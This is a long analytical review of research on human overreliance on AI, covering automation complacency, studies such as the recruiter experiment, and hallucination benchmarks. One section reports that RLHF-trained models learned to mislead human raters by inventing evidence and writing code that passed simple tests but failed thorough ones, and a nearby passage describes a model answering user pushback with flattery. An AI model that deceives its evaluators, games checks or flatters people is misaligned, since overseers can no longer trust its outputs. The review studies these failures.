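Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, set out what follows when people choose a model's tasks in this way. A benchmark uses a fixed set of questions. In ordinary use, people pick the questions, and they pick those they think the model can answer. Vafa and colleagues define human-deployed performance as

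Σₓ h(x | f) · t(x, f(x))

Here f is the model, x is a question and f(x) is the model's answer. t(x, f(x)) is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and h(x | f) is the share of the model's use that goes to question x. The sum is the proportion of questions people actually ask the model that it answers correctly. It equals one minus the error rate e in the harm identity.

A model that can answer more questions correctly may still do worse overall, because the model also affects which questions users give it. In Vafa and colleagues' example, one model can do only arithmetic. A second can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but, oddly, not single-variable calculus. The second model can answer everything the first can and more, so it can't do worse on any fixed test. But a user who sees the first model fail at everything else will give it only arithmetic, while a user who sees the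 second succeed at multivariable calculus may conclude that it can do all mathematics and give it single-variable problems that it can't solve.

Suppose there are 100 questions of each kind. The first model gets the 100 arithmetic questions and answers all of them correctly. The second gets all 300 questions and answers 200 correctly, so its deployed performance is two-thirds. Its user has received 100 wrong answers and the first model's user none. (The second user has also received 100 more right answers, so whether the better model does more net harm depends on how the user would have handled calculus alone.)

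Vafa and colleagues prove that such a reversal is possible for any two models where one dominates the other in this way, as long as neither is always right or always wrong. The proof shows only that some way of choosing questions would produce the reversal. Whether people choose questions that way depends on what the researchers call the human generalisation function, which is a person's belief that a model will answer one question correctly after seeing its answer to another.

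To measure how people generalise from one of an AI system's answers to another, researchers collected 18,972 judgements on questions from 79 tasks, ranging from law and medicine to logic puzzles. Participants estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question and then revised their estimate. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, participants did not change their estimates. The researchers therefore used a small language model called BERT to look for pairs that would change people's estimates, and collected more judgements on those.

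BERT could predict people's inferences fairly well. It predicted that people would revise their beliefs more often after a wrong answer (46% of the time) than after a right one (32%). Reasonable inferences could still mislead people. Llama 2, one of the tested models, correctly tracked players swapping positions in a football match, which made people more confident that it would answer an almost identical question correctly, but it got that question wrong.

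### When mistakes are costly

The researchers then compared BERT's predictions of people's beliefs with the actual answers of eight language models. All eight are now of historical interest only. The score runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when people expect success on questions the model gets right and doubt it on questions the model gets wrong. It gives more weight to errors for more cautious users. Someone who would use a model only when at least 99% sure of its answer, for instance, is treating a wrong answer as 99 times as important as a right one. These are the scores for four of the models:

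| How sure the user must be | Alpaca (7B) | Llama 2 (70B) | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 50% | 0.466 | 0.512 | 0.528 | 0.569 |
| At least 90% | 0.397 | 0.393 | 0.397 | 0.408 |
| At least 95% | 0.393 | 0.384 | 0.386 | 0.386 |
| At least 99% | 0.392 | 0.381 | 0.382 | 0.379 |

GPT-4 had the best score of all eight models at the 50% threshold and the worst at 99%, where the much weaker Alpaca came first. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence when mistakes have serious consequences. This seems to directly support the idea that a more capable system can be more dangerous.

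The results support a narrower claim. All eight scores are within 0.013 of each other at the 99% threshold and rest on 500 sampled pairs of questions, so the models' ranking could easily be due to chance. The score also doesn't measure how many errors a model makes. At this threshold, errors count 99 times as much as right answers, so the score is almost exactly people's average doubt about the questions the model gets wrong. By this measure, people gave Alpaca about a 61% chance of being right on the questions it got wrong, and GPT-4 about 62%.

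People were about equally bad at predicting each model's mistakes. If they acted on their predictions, they would give each model a similar share of the questions it gets wrong, so the model that gets fewer wrong would do less harm. GPT-4 would do more harm only if people gave it more work or more important work. They may well do so in practice, but the survey could not test this because participants judged unnamed models from a single answer and never chose whether to use one.

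### Expecting AI to find hard what people find hard

In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2025) argue that people generalise badly because they assume the same things are difficult for AI as for humans, which the paper calls human projection. A person who can solve a hard equation can almost certainly add, and a person who can't add probably can't solve the equation. Both inferences can fail for a language model.

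Researchers gave 414 school mathematics problems to ChatGPT 3.5, which is several generations old. It solved 82% of them, compared with 67% for an average person, but its chance of success was unrelated to how hard people found the problem. Participants nevertheless expected it to do worse on problems that were hard for people. They also lost more confidence in it after it failed an easy problem than after it failed a hard one, and gained more after it solved a hard problem than after it solved an easy one.

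A second experiment let participants learn from experience. It used a set of easy problems, on which people did better than the AI (78% to 66%), and a set of hard ones, on which the AI did better than people (66% to 23%). The best policy was to use the AI only for the hard set. Participants chose between a human and the AI 60 times, and saw after each choice whether the one they picked had succeeded. They then decided which to use for the rest.

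When the AI had a name and typed out its answers like a chatbot, 34% of participants ended up using it for everything, and 55% found the best policy. When it was presented as a "black box", 15% ended up using it for everything, and 73% found the best policy. Each group had fewer than 60 people, so the sizes of these effects are uncertain. Still, many people overused a partly competent system even after a good deal of feedback, and a more human presentation seems to have made this worse, much as a conversational tone can make false answers more credible.

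Projection also affects which errors drive users away from a system. Dreyfuss and Raux showed about 900 current or expectant parents real mistakes made by Dewey, a parenting-advice chatbot. If a parent asks which car seat to buy, an answer about where to install the seat and an answer about brands of baby food are equally useless, but the first is a more understandable mistake. After seeing understandable mistakes, 49% of participants chose a link to the chatbot over a link to parenting articles, compared with 39% after seeing strange ones.

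A system whose mistakes look sensible keeps more of its users than one that makes bizarre ones equally often. Dewey lost users because of its bizarre mistakes, which was unfortunate because most of its answers were very useful.

The diagram experiment is evidence on the other side. Anthis and colleagues made the tool fail on either the simplest diagrams or the most complex ones, and predicted that failures on simple diagrams would put people off more. Average bids were 23 cents after failures on simple diagrams and 25 cents after failures on complex ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Participants saw the tasks in order of difficulty, unlike in ordinary use, and then saw a summary of the results, so the pattern of failures was easy to spot. Anthis and colleagues suggest that people may not mind an oddly uneven tool if they can tell where it fails.

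### What users question in real conversations

Almost all of these experiments told participants when the system was wrong. Real users mostly have to find out for themselves, by checking an answer or from what they already know. To measure how often users visibly try, Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, used a language model to classify users' replies in 98,007 chatbot conversations, which contained 489,283 pairs of an answer and the user's reply. In about three-quarters of the pairs, the user was replying to a claim or recommendation that could be checked. Users asked for evidence or confirmation, or disputed the answer, in 28.7% of those replies.

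That is more scepticism than the experiments on fluent wording might suggest, but the figure does not estimate how many errors people catch. Biswas and Lin did not measure whether the answers were right, so some users may have disputed correct ones. Users who checked elsewhere and then carried on count as having accepted the answer. The data also leave out every answer that got no reply, including the last one in a conversation, which may be the one the user acted on. The users had either shared their conversations publicly or agreed to have them collected, so they may not be typical.

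The answers often gave users little to check. About 32% appeared to invoke research, experts or some other outside authority, while 1.3% contained a written web address. The 32% figure is probably too high, since only about two-thirds of a small sample of these answers actually did so. Cautious wording made little difference to what users did next. When an answer expressed uncertainty, users were about 10% more likely to check it and about 4% more likely to dispute it, relative to accepting it.

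Users seem to learn only a little from mistakes as a conversation goes on. They disputed an answer 24.6 percentage points more often straight after disputing the previous one than after accepting it, but 18.3 points of that gap remained when Biswas and Lin shuffled the order of replies within each conversation. Most of the gap therefore arises because users dispute more answers throughout some conversations than others, and only about 6 points depend on what had just happened. The analysis does not follow people from one conversation to the next, so it can't show whether they become warier over months.

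Users also scrutinised answers more in some subjects than in others. Among conversations with at least five relevant exchanges, 14% of those about technical help were in the most sceptical tenth, compared with 5% of those about writing. One plausible reason is that faulty code often fails as soon as the user runs it, while a wrong claim in an essay can go unnoticed until someone who knows the subject reads it.

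## How people check automation as it becomes more reliable

A programmer whose AI assistant breaks something every day will keep testing its code. If the assistant breaks something only twice a year, the programmer may stop testing. The share of errors the programmer misses, m in the harm identity, would then rise because the error rate had fallen.

The effect of reduced checking depends on what share of errors users missed beforehand. Suppose a system is wrong 10% of the time and its users miss half of its errors, so 50 errors get through in 1,000 uses. If the error rate falls to 2%, at most 20 can get through, even if users stop checking altogether. But if users had been missing only a tenth of the errors, 10 would have got through before the improvement, and 20 would get through after it if they stopped checking. A fivefold cut in the error rate can make each use more dangerous only if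 people were catching more than four-fifths of the errors beforehand.

### Why people check less

Checking a reliable system usually takes more time than it saves. Suppose a check takes two minutes and finds any error there is. If the system is wrong one time in five, its user finds an error for every ten minutes of checking. If it is wrong one time in 100, finding an error takes 200 minutes. If catching an error saves an hour of work, checking the second system wastes the user's time, and the user might sensibly stop. But the error would often hurt someone other than the person who spends time checking.

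Rare errors also get past people who are trying to find them. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* describes research in which people became worse at spotting infrequent, unpredictable signals the longer they watched for them. Nobody seems able to sustain this attention efficiently for hours. Operators of systems that fail once in 10 million hours of use also tend to underestimate the chance of a failure.

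Skill also fades without practice. Someone who supervises a system instead of doing the task may lose the ability to recognise a bad answer, or to take over when the system fails. The cases a very reliable system leaves to its supervisor are likely to be hard, so the supervisor needs more skill but gets less practice. This loss probably takes months or years, so experiments that last an hour or two will mostly miss it.

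### Watching for rare failures

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, reported what they called the first experimental evidence that automation makes people worse at monitoring. Forty people used a flight simulator on a personal computer over four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated routine checked for system malfunctions, and the researchers recorded how well people noticed when the routine failed. For some people, the routine detected a constant share of malfunctions, either low or high. For others, the share switched between low and high every ten minutes.

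In one experiment, people whose automation had constant reliability were substantially worse at noticing its failures after about 20 minutes than people whose automation varied in reliability. When monitoring was their only task, people noticed failures very efficiently whether reliability was constant or varied, so competition for attention seems to be a large part of the problem. The experiment mainly compared constant with varying reliability, rather than high with low, although it is often a starting point for the idea that better automation makes people careless. A chatbot's reliability varies a lot from task to task, which might keep its users alert if they could tell when it was changing.

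In *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems*, Bailey and Scerbo (2007) tested the effect of reliability more directly. In two studies, participants flew a simulated aircraft by hand while monitoring several displays for failures. The researchers also tested whether participants would notice a single automation failure over three sessions. As reliability rose, participants trusted the automation more and monitored it less well. At realistic levels of reliability, their monitoring was severely impaired. It also got worse as they gained experience with the system, and was poorest when the monitoring task was mentally demanding.

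This is fairly strong evidence that m rises with reliability when people are busy with something else. Bailey (2004), in *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity*, adds that operators who reported more trust and confidence in automation, and more frequent use of it, were worse monitors. (This dissertation appears to describe the same two studies, so it is not a replication.)

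The mechanism is less certain. One plausible explanation is that people's minds wander more when a system seems to need less supervision. *Out of the Loop, in Your Bubble*, a study by researchers at the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, tested this with 16 volunteers supervising automation of varying reliability. It found that mind wandering was independent of reliability, but with so few people, it could easily have missed a moderate effect.

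### The 70% estimate

Wickens and Dixon (2007) estimated that an aid must be about 70% reliable to be better than no aid at all. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* still cites them for a critical threshold of 70–75%, though the number is much less certain than it looks.

Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012) explain in *Separation Management* how Wickens and Dixon arrived at the 70% figure. Wickens and Dixon took 35 comparisons of people's performance with and without an imperfect aid from 16 studies. They scored each comparison 1 if the aid helped significantly, −1 if it did significant harm and 0 if there was no significant difference, with a few scores of 2 or −2 where a study had tested several levels of reliability. The straight line they fitted to the scores crossed zero at a reliability of 70%, with a 95% confidence interval from 63% to 77%.

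Rein and colleagues redid the analysis for the US Federal Aviation Administration, which wanted to know whether its software for predicting conflicts between aircraft was accurate enough to show to more air traffic controllers. They dropped seven of the studies, mostly because they lacked a usable comparison with unaided performance, and added three others. They also measured the size of each effect instead of its statistical significance. The line now crossed zero at 65%, but the confidence interval ran from 39% to 72%.

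Even that interval rests on little evidence. An aid made performance worse in only two of the 12 studies, and both came from the same research group and used similar flight tasks. Without those two, there would be no crossing point to estimate. Reliability explained about a quarter of the variation in how much an aid helped or hurt. An aid that was 64% reliable made drone operators somewhat worse at their secondary tasks, while one that was 67% reliable greatly helped people searching a display.

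The type of error also mattered. One of the two studies compared two aids that were each 60% reliable. The aid that raised false alarms 80% of the time when nothing was wrong did serious damage, while the one that missed 80% of real events had no statistically clear effect.

On the whole, these studies count against the idea that a better system is more dangerous. People did better with more reliable aids, and the aids that did harm were among the least reliable. But in every task studied, people could see all the raw information and knew that the aid could be wrong. Someone who asks a chatbot about an unfamiliar area of law usually can't see the raw information, so an error rate that would be harmless in a cockpit display might be harmful in a chatbot's answers.

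### Taking over when automation fails

Automation can also stop working altogether, leaving a person to do the task. The "lumberjack effect" is the idea that more automation improves routine performance but worsens performance after such a failure, as a taller tree has farther to fall. It is based on a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. For example, an aid that only highlights abnormal symptoms is less automated than one that recommends a treatment.

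Because the experiments measured different things, the researchers ranked the conditions within each experiment and calculated rank correlations, which run from −1 to 1. The average correlation between the degree of automation and performance was 0.51 in routine use and −0.34 when people had to take over. The correlations were stronger, at 0.68 and −0.90, in the six experiments that compared a system that only analysed information with one that selected an action. Ranks show the direction of an effect but not its size, and only nine of the 18 experiments tested what happened after a failure.

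Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, looked for the same trade-off among expert operators doing realistic tasks in a full-scale simulator and did not find it. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, replied that features of the simulation and measurements made the study an unsuitable test. Several of them had worked on the original meta-analysis, so they had a stake in the answer. Without another experiment on experts, it's hard to say how far the effect extends beyond laboratory tasks, in which most participants were students.

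A high degree of automation is different from high reliability. Two chatbots could be equally accurate even if one finds relevant articles and the other writes the diagnosis. The lumberjack effect suggests that users of the second would be less prepared for its failure, even though it fails just as often.

### Recruiters with better and worse AI

In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua tested whether better AI makes professionals less careful. He hired 181 recruiters through a freelancing platform for an hour each, paid their usual rates, and offered a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. Each recruiter chose which of 44 applicants to interview for a software engineering job, judging them only on mathematical ability. Dell'Acqua built the applications from an international survey that had tested people's numeracy, so he knew which choices were correct.

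Dell'Acqua randomly assigned the recruiters to four groups of about 45. One group had no AI. The others received recommendations from an AI that was right about 75% of the time, about 85% of the time or always. The two imperfect AIs came from an earlier project in which about 400 software engineers had written algorithms for the same data. The 85% version was the best of those algorithms, and the 75% version combined two average ones. He told recruiters roughly how accurate their AI was. They judged four applications without it and eight with it, learning after each whether they had been right. The results come from the last 32 applications, for which recruiters got no feedback. He left out 19 recruiters who failed an attention check, though including them gave similar results.

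| Group | How often recruiters followed the AI | Recruiters' accuracy | Seconds per application |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 72.3% | 20 |
| AI with 75% accuracy | 53% | 75.4% | 30 |
| AI with 85% accuracy | 74% | 74.4% | 19 |
| Perfect AI | 85% | 84.8% | 19 |

Recruiters with the weaker AI spent about 11 seconds longer on each application than those with the better one, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. They did not open significantly more sections of each application, so they seem to have spent the extra time thinking, or perhaps reading more slowly. Dell'Acqua interprets this as recruiters making less effort when the AI is good, and offers a mathematical model in which a more precise AI can lower the combined accuracy of the person and the AI because the person makes less effort.

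The averages in the table also give a rough estimate of the missed-error share, m. In 100 applications, the weaker AI was wrong about 25 times, and recruiters rejected its advice about 47 times. Each rejection either corrected an error or changed a right answer to a wrong one. Recruiters ended up almost exactly as accurate as the AI, so they must have done each about equally often, correcting 23 or 24 of its 25 errors. The better AI was wrong about 15 times. Recruiters rejected its advice about 26 times and ended up 11 points less accurate than it was, so they corrected about 8 errors and changed about 18 right answers to wrong ones. By this estimate, m rose from about 5% with the weaker AI to nearly 50% with the better one.

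The 5% looks implausibly good. If recruiters had ignored the weaker AI, and their errors had been unrelated to its errors, they would still have agreed with it 61% of the time instead of 53%. The published averages are also adjusted for differences between recruiters and applications. The direction of the effect is probably right, but the exact values deserve little weight.

A large rise in m had almost no effect on overall accuracy because recruiters with the weaker AI also rejected more good advice. The harm identity includes the system's errors that people miss, but not the right answers that they replace with wrong ones.

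### Whether the recruiters should have been there at all

Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, draws a different lesson from the same experiment, which is that firms should take people out of simple prediction tasks like this one instead of trying to keep them attentive. The better AI was right 85% of the time on its own but only 74.4% with a recruiter overseeing it. Recruiters using the weaker AI added essentially nothing to its 75% accuracy.

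That seems right for the task Dell'Acqua set. Recruiters lost 15 points even with the perfect AI because they overruled it. McCarley (2020) found similar behaviour in an experiment in which people tried to detect a signal with help from an automated aid that also gave a confidence rating. The aid would be right about 93% of the time if it had no bias towards either answer. People still used it poorly, and benefited much less from it than pairs of people benefit from each other. McCarley attributes this to disuse, the opposite of the complacency Dell'Acqua had in mind.

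Collins also doubts that the headline result would replicate. The groups with imperfect AI differed by one point in simple accuracy, which could easily be due to chance (p = 0.52). The difference approached significance only on a ten-point scale that combined each decision with the recruiter's confidence in it. On that scale, the weaker AI's group scored 7.37 and the better AI's group 7.16 (p = 0.06, or 0.05 with more controls). Dell'Acqua writes that he registered both measures in advance. Collins believed that the registration listed the confidence measure as the main one, but could not check because the registration was under embargo.

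The wording of the instructions is another problem. Recruiters with the better AI read that it had performed "very well" and made "a few mistakes", while the others read that theirs had performed "well" and made "some mistakes". Nobody can tell whether recruiters responded to these phrases or to the percentages. Collins suspects that the percentages had no effect. If so, a more modest description of the better AI might have kept people alert without reducing accuracy. He is more confident that the difference in time would replicate.

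Popular accounts have overstated the result. Recruiters with high-quality AI made slightly better decisions than those with no AI, though the difference was not significant. A passage that Collins quotes from Ethan Mollick's book *Co-Intelligence* says their decisions were worse. The experiment shows that a ten-point improvement in an AI's accuracy may not improve its users' decisions, not that it made them worse.

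### Adopting wrong answers

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, studied whether people correct a language model when it is wrong. More than 420 people and GPT-5-mini, a small model from 2025, answered 1,886 questions from nine existing collections, covering science, factual knowledge, long documents and the detection of deception. On the eight collections in the main comparison, the model was right 68.9% of the time, while a majority vote of the people who answered each question was right 49.9% of the time.

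For the questions on which the model was least confident, the researchers also showed participants the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. This raised people's accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the model's own 37.7%. Seeing these answers improved people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points when the model was right and by 5.3 points when it was wrong, though the smaller improvement could have been due to chance.

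Xu and colleagues call this overreliance, but their numbers show only that people gained little from the model's help when it was wrong. On those questions, people with help did no worse than people without it, and this part of the analysis covered only 122 questions. The individual responses are better evidence of overreliance. On tedious questions, participants used a wrong suggestion as a shortcut instead of checking it. They also tended to settle on the model's first answer even when its second was correct.

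### A fallible second checker

A checker that misses many errors can still be useful. Radpour (2026), in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, argues this about laboratory safety, responding to researchers who judged language models unsafe because the models identified fewer than 70% of hazards. Suppose a scientist notices 80% of hazards and an AI assistant notices 70%. If their misses are unrelated, both will miss a hazard only 6% of the time (0.2 × 0.3), compared with 20% for the scientist alone. If the scientist is tired and notices only half of the hazards, the AI cuts the misses from 50% to 15%.

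This calculation, which is not an experimental result, leaves a surprisingly large margin for complacency. If the AI made the scientist less careful, the scientist's own detection rate would have to fall from 80% to about 33% before the pair missed as many hazards as the scientist used to miss alone. Radpour also cites clinical research in which AI support cut diagnostic errors from 22% to 12%.

The margin shrinks if the scientist and the AI tend to overlook the same hazards, or if the scientist ignores the AI's warnings. Radpour accepts that the danger is greatest when people defer uncritically to the AI, because they then miss whatever it misses. A scientist who stopped looking for hazards would miss the 30% that the AI misses. But if the AI noticed 90% of them, that scientist would still miss fewer hazards than a scientist working alone.

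Deferring completely to an AI system adds errors only if the system is less accurate than the person would be alone. Both of Dell'Acqua's imperfect AIs were more accurate than his unaided recruiters, so a recruiter who accepted every recommendation would not have made more errors than one working alone.

The order of work also matters. In Radpour's laboratory, the scientist does the work first, and the AI then looks for what the scientist missed. Most people instead let a chatbot do the work and then check it themselves, which is the arrangement most vulnerable to inattention.

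### Remedies for inattention

Telling people to be careful does not seem to be enough. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review by Parasuraman and Manzey, concludes that complacency affects experts as well as novices and that simple practice does not overcome it. Training and instructions also do not prevent people from following bad automated advice. Remedies that change the task itself are more promising.

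A person who must answer before seeing the system's advice can't simply accept it, and keeps practising the skill. Disagreements between the two also show where to look harder. Suppose a doctor is right on about 80% of yes-or-no questions and an AI on about 90%, and their errors are unrelated. They will disagree on about 26% of the questions and both be wrong on only about 2%, so a careful second look at the disagreements could remove most of the errors.

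The drawback of answering before seeing the AI's answer is that people may stick to their own answers even when they know the aid is better, as most did in Dzindolet and colleagues' camouflaged-soldier studies. Answering first also takes as long as working without AI, so it makes most sense where errors have serious consequences and the person is roughly as good as the system.

Xu and colleagues tried a lighter version, in which the model divided each question into parts and people answered the parts on which it was least confident. The paper is inconsistent about whether people could see the model's answers to these parts. The benefit no longer depended on whether the model had been right, but it depended heavily on the type of question. Accuracy rose by 25 percentage points on questions about long texts and fell by 42 on graduate-level science questions. It did not change on detecting deception,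 because the parts covered the topic of a conversation, such as gardening advice, and not whether the AI in it was behaving suspiciously.

An organisation can insert known errors into a reliable system's output so that checkers find errors often enough to stay alert. If a system makes 10 errors in 1,000 outputs, planting 40 more makes errors five times as common. The organisation can also use the planted errors to estimate what share of real errors checkers miss, which is otherwise hard to measure. If checkers catch 30 of the 40, they are probably missing about a quarter of the real errors too, as long as the planted ones are equally hard to spot.

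The evidence for planting errors to keep checkers alert is indirect. Parasuraman and colleagues found that people monitored automation better when its reliability kept changing, and Dell'Acqua's recruiters spent longer on each application when their AI was worse, but neither experiment planted errors in an otherwise reliable system. Planting errors may also lead people to reject more correct advice, as the recruiters who expected more errors did. Someone also has to catch the planted errors that checkers miss before they reach a patient or customer.

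If people can't stay alert through thousands of correct answers, the system could handle the cases where its confidence is high and pass the rest to them. Xu and colleagues tested several rules for dividing questions between people and the model according to confidence. With the best rule, 69.3% of answers were correct, compared with 68.9% for the model alone, but the study was far too small to tell whether a difference of that size was real.

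The gain was small for two reasons. People were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of the questions, so even a perfect rule would have reached only about 78% accuracy. The model was also about as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones, and on the questions about deception, its confidence distinguished them no better than chance. The rules ended up assigning 93% to 99% of the questions to the model.

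People also did poorly on the questions that were left. People working alone correctly answered 28% of those that were hardest for the model, 9 percentage points below the model's own score. The participants were members of the public, and specialists might do much better on specialist questions. Still, a question's difficulty for the model is weak evidence that a person will find it easy.

Automation of this kind saves a lot of checking, but people miss every error in the cases the system handles alone. It is still an improvement if the system's confident answers are wrong less often than answers that a bored person has checked. An organisation can find out by having people check a random sample of the automated cases, which is much less work than checking them all.

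## Whether more capable language models make errors that are harder to catch

Even an attentive checker will miss an error that looks just like a right answer. Such errors may make up a growing share of all errors as language models improve, because developers can most easily train away the mistakes that people notice.

A rise in the share of errors that users miss, m, would do no harm by itself, because the number they miss can still fall. Suppose a model makes 60 obvious errors and 40 subtle ones, and its users miss a tenth of the obvious errors and four-fifths of the subtle ones. They miss 38 errors out of 100. If the next version makes 10 obvious errors and 30 subtle ones, users who miss each kind at the same rates miss 25 out of 40. The share rises from 38% to about 63%, while the number of missed errors falls from 38 to 25.

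The danger is greater if a better model also answers questions that it should decline. Suppose an older model gets 40 questions in 100 right, declines 45 and gets 15 wrong, while a newer one gets 65 right, declines 5 and gets 30 wrong. The newer model is much more accurate but makes twice as many errors. Each question that moves from declined to wrong makes a failure harder to catch, because everyone can see that a model has declined to answer, but some people will miss a wrong answer. A benchmark that counts only right answers would show the gain of 25 points but not the extra errors.

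### From no answer to a wrong answer

In a 2024 study in *Nature*, Lexin Zhou and colleagues compared successive models in three families: OpenAI's GPT, Meta's LLaMA, and BLOOM, which an open scientific collaboration developed. According to Universitat Politècnica de València's *Large artificial intelligence language models, increasingly unreliable*, the newer models were much more likely to give a wrong answer when they could have declined to answer. People tend to decline more often as questions get harder, but the models did not, so users could not rely on a refusal as a sign that a question was too difficult for the model.

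The models did worse on tasks that people find hard, but they also made mistakes on easy ones. The researchers concluded that there was no "safe zone" in which a user could stop checking. The newest models improved mainly on the hard tasks, which widened the gap between where people expected failures and where they happened.

The team also asked people to judge the models' answers, with "I'm not sure" as an option. People could tell which tasks were difficult, but they still often accepted wrong answers to them. This suggests that m was high on hard questions. It does not show that m rose from older models to newer ones, and the university's account gives no figures for that change.

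Science Media Centre Spain's *Worsens the reliability of large language models, such as generative AI* (2024) collected outside experts' reactions, which were mostly favourable but raised several problems. Josep Curto noted that the human checkers were not experts. Andreas Kaltenbrunner pointed out that some of the tasks, such as anagrams and additions, are particularly hard for language models and that few people use them for such tasks. Pablo Haya complained that Nature took more than a year to publish the article, so the models tested dated from 2023. He tried some of the article's example prompts on a preview of OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason before answering, and the preview did significantly better than GPT-4 had.

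The researchers said the same problems persisted in o1 and in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Both claims could be right, since a model can fail less often and still fail in the same ways. All of these models are now obsolete, but newer ones still get some easy questions wrong. *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) describes Humanity's First Exam, a Google DeepMind test of whether models get easy questions right every time, on which the best model scored 92.4%.

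That is a demanding standard, and the other 7.6% is not an error rate. If a model got an easy question wrong once in 100 tries, and examiners asked it that question ten times, it would have about a 10% chance of getting it wrong at least once. A user who asks once would almost always get the right answer, and would have little reason to expect a wrong one.

### Training for approval

Developers often train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare or rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and the developers adjust the first model to get higher predicted ratings. This rewards answers that look right to the raters, so when raters can't tell a right answer from a convincing wrong one, it rewards both equally.

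In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Jiaxin Wen and colleagues (2024) had people judge answers that a model gave before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The model answered questions about a long passage in one task and wrote short programs in the other, and people had three to ten minutes to judge each answer. Training made people more likely to approve the answers but did not make the answers correct more often. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by about 24 percentage points on the reading task and 18 on the programming task.

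The trained models had become better at defending wrong answers, although nobody had asked them to. On the reading task, they invented or selectively quoted evidence and built consistent arguments for false conclusions. On the programming task, they wrote code that was harder to read and that passed people's simple tests but failed more thorough ones.

This is the clearest evidence that m can rise, because the models' competence hardly changed. For the same reason, it is evidence about a training method, not about capability. A developer could apply the method to a weak model or avoid it with a strong one. The models were small even for 2024, and people with more time might have caught more of the errors. Still, the effect was large. If people had been accepting 40% of wrong answers, then after a rise of 24 points the error rate would have to fall by about three-eighths just to keep accepted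 errors from increasing.

When a user challenges a suspected error, the model may respond with more persuasion. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* describes a Harvard study in which professionals at Boston Consulting Group tried to expose mistakes in a model's output. The more they pushed back, the more the model used techniques such as flattery. Challenging a model is probably the most common way to check it, since it takes only a few words, but it is a poor test if the model argues well for wrong answers.

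### Why guessing pays

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Adam Kalai and colleagues (2025) explain why a model answers when it doesn't know. Part of the reason lies in the first stage of training, in which a model learns to imitate a huge collection of text. A model can learn spelling well because spelling follows patterns, but a stranger's birthday follows none, so the model has little to go on if that birthday appears only once in the text. They show mathematically that if a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a model should be expected to get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong after this stage.

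Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know" in such cases, but they argue that most benchmarks discourage this by giving one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or an "I don't know". A model that is only 20% sure of an answer can expect 0.2 points from guessing and none from declining, so it should always guess.

Suppose two models each know the answers to 70 of 100 questions. The first declines to answer the other 30 and scores 70. The second guesses, gets 6 of them right and scores 76, so it ranks higher even though it gave 24 false answers. If graders deducted a point for each wrong answer, the first model would still score 70 and the second would score 52.

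Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model how confident it must be to answer and setting the penalty for wrong answers to match. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses *k*, a model that is right with probability *p* can expect *p* − *k*(1 − *p*) points from answering, which is positive only when *p* exceeds *k*/(1 + *k*). Answering is worthwhile above 50% confidence if the penalty is 1 point, above 75% if it is 3, and above 90% if it is 9. The penalty could be high for a test of medical advice and low for a test of party ideas.

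The argument explains why developers who compete on benchmarks might build models that guess. It does not show how much of the guessing in today's models comes from this competition. Users may also encourage guessing by preferring a definite answer to a refusal.

### What models in late 2026 do when they don't know

Jackson, Keating and colleagues at Artificial Analysis, a company that compares different developers' AI models, introduced a test with a penalty of this kind in *AA-Omniscience* (2025). The test's main score is the percentage of questions a model gets right minus the percentage it gets wrong, so guessing raises the score on average only when the guess is more likely to be right than wrong. When the company launched the test, all but three models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one (Artificial Analysis, *AA-Omniscience*, 2025).

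The current version has 3,000 questions, which models must answer without web search or other tools, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*. It also reports a "hallucination rate", the share of wrong answers among the questions that a model did not get right. A model with a 50% rate answered half of those questions wrongly and declined the rest. The rate is easy to misread as the share of all the model's answers that were false.

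The table combines scores from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) and its leaderboard for the test, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. The figures that the company did not state were calculated from its published scores, so they are approximate.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers as a share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | 48% | 2% | 50% | 4% | 4% |
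| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | 58% | 5% | 37% | 11% | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 65% | 17% | 17% | 50% | 21% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (Anthropic) | 68% | 22% | 10% | 69% | 24% |

Among these four models, those that answer more questions correctly also answer more incorrectly. For every 100 questions, Fable 5.1 gets 20 more right than Argon and 20 more wrong, so both have a main score of 46. Fable is the better choice for someone who can easily check the answers, while Argon is better for someone who will act on them unchecked and would lose more from a wrong answer than they would gain from a right one.

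Four models from two companies are too few to establish a general rule, and the companies' choices seem to matter more than capability does. Carbon knows almost as much as the Claude models and makes less than a third as many errors, which shows that a very capable model can decline to guess. However, Google initially offered both of its models only to selected users. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives hallucination rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol.

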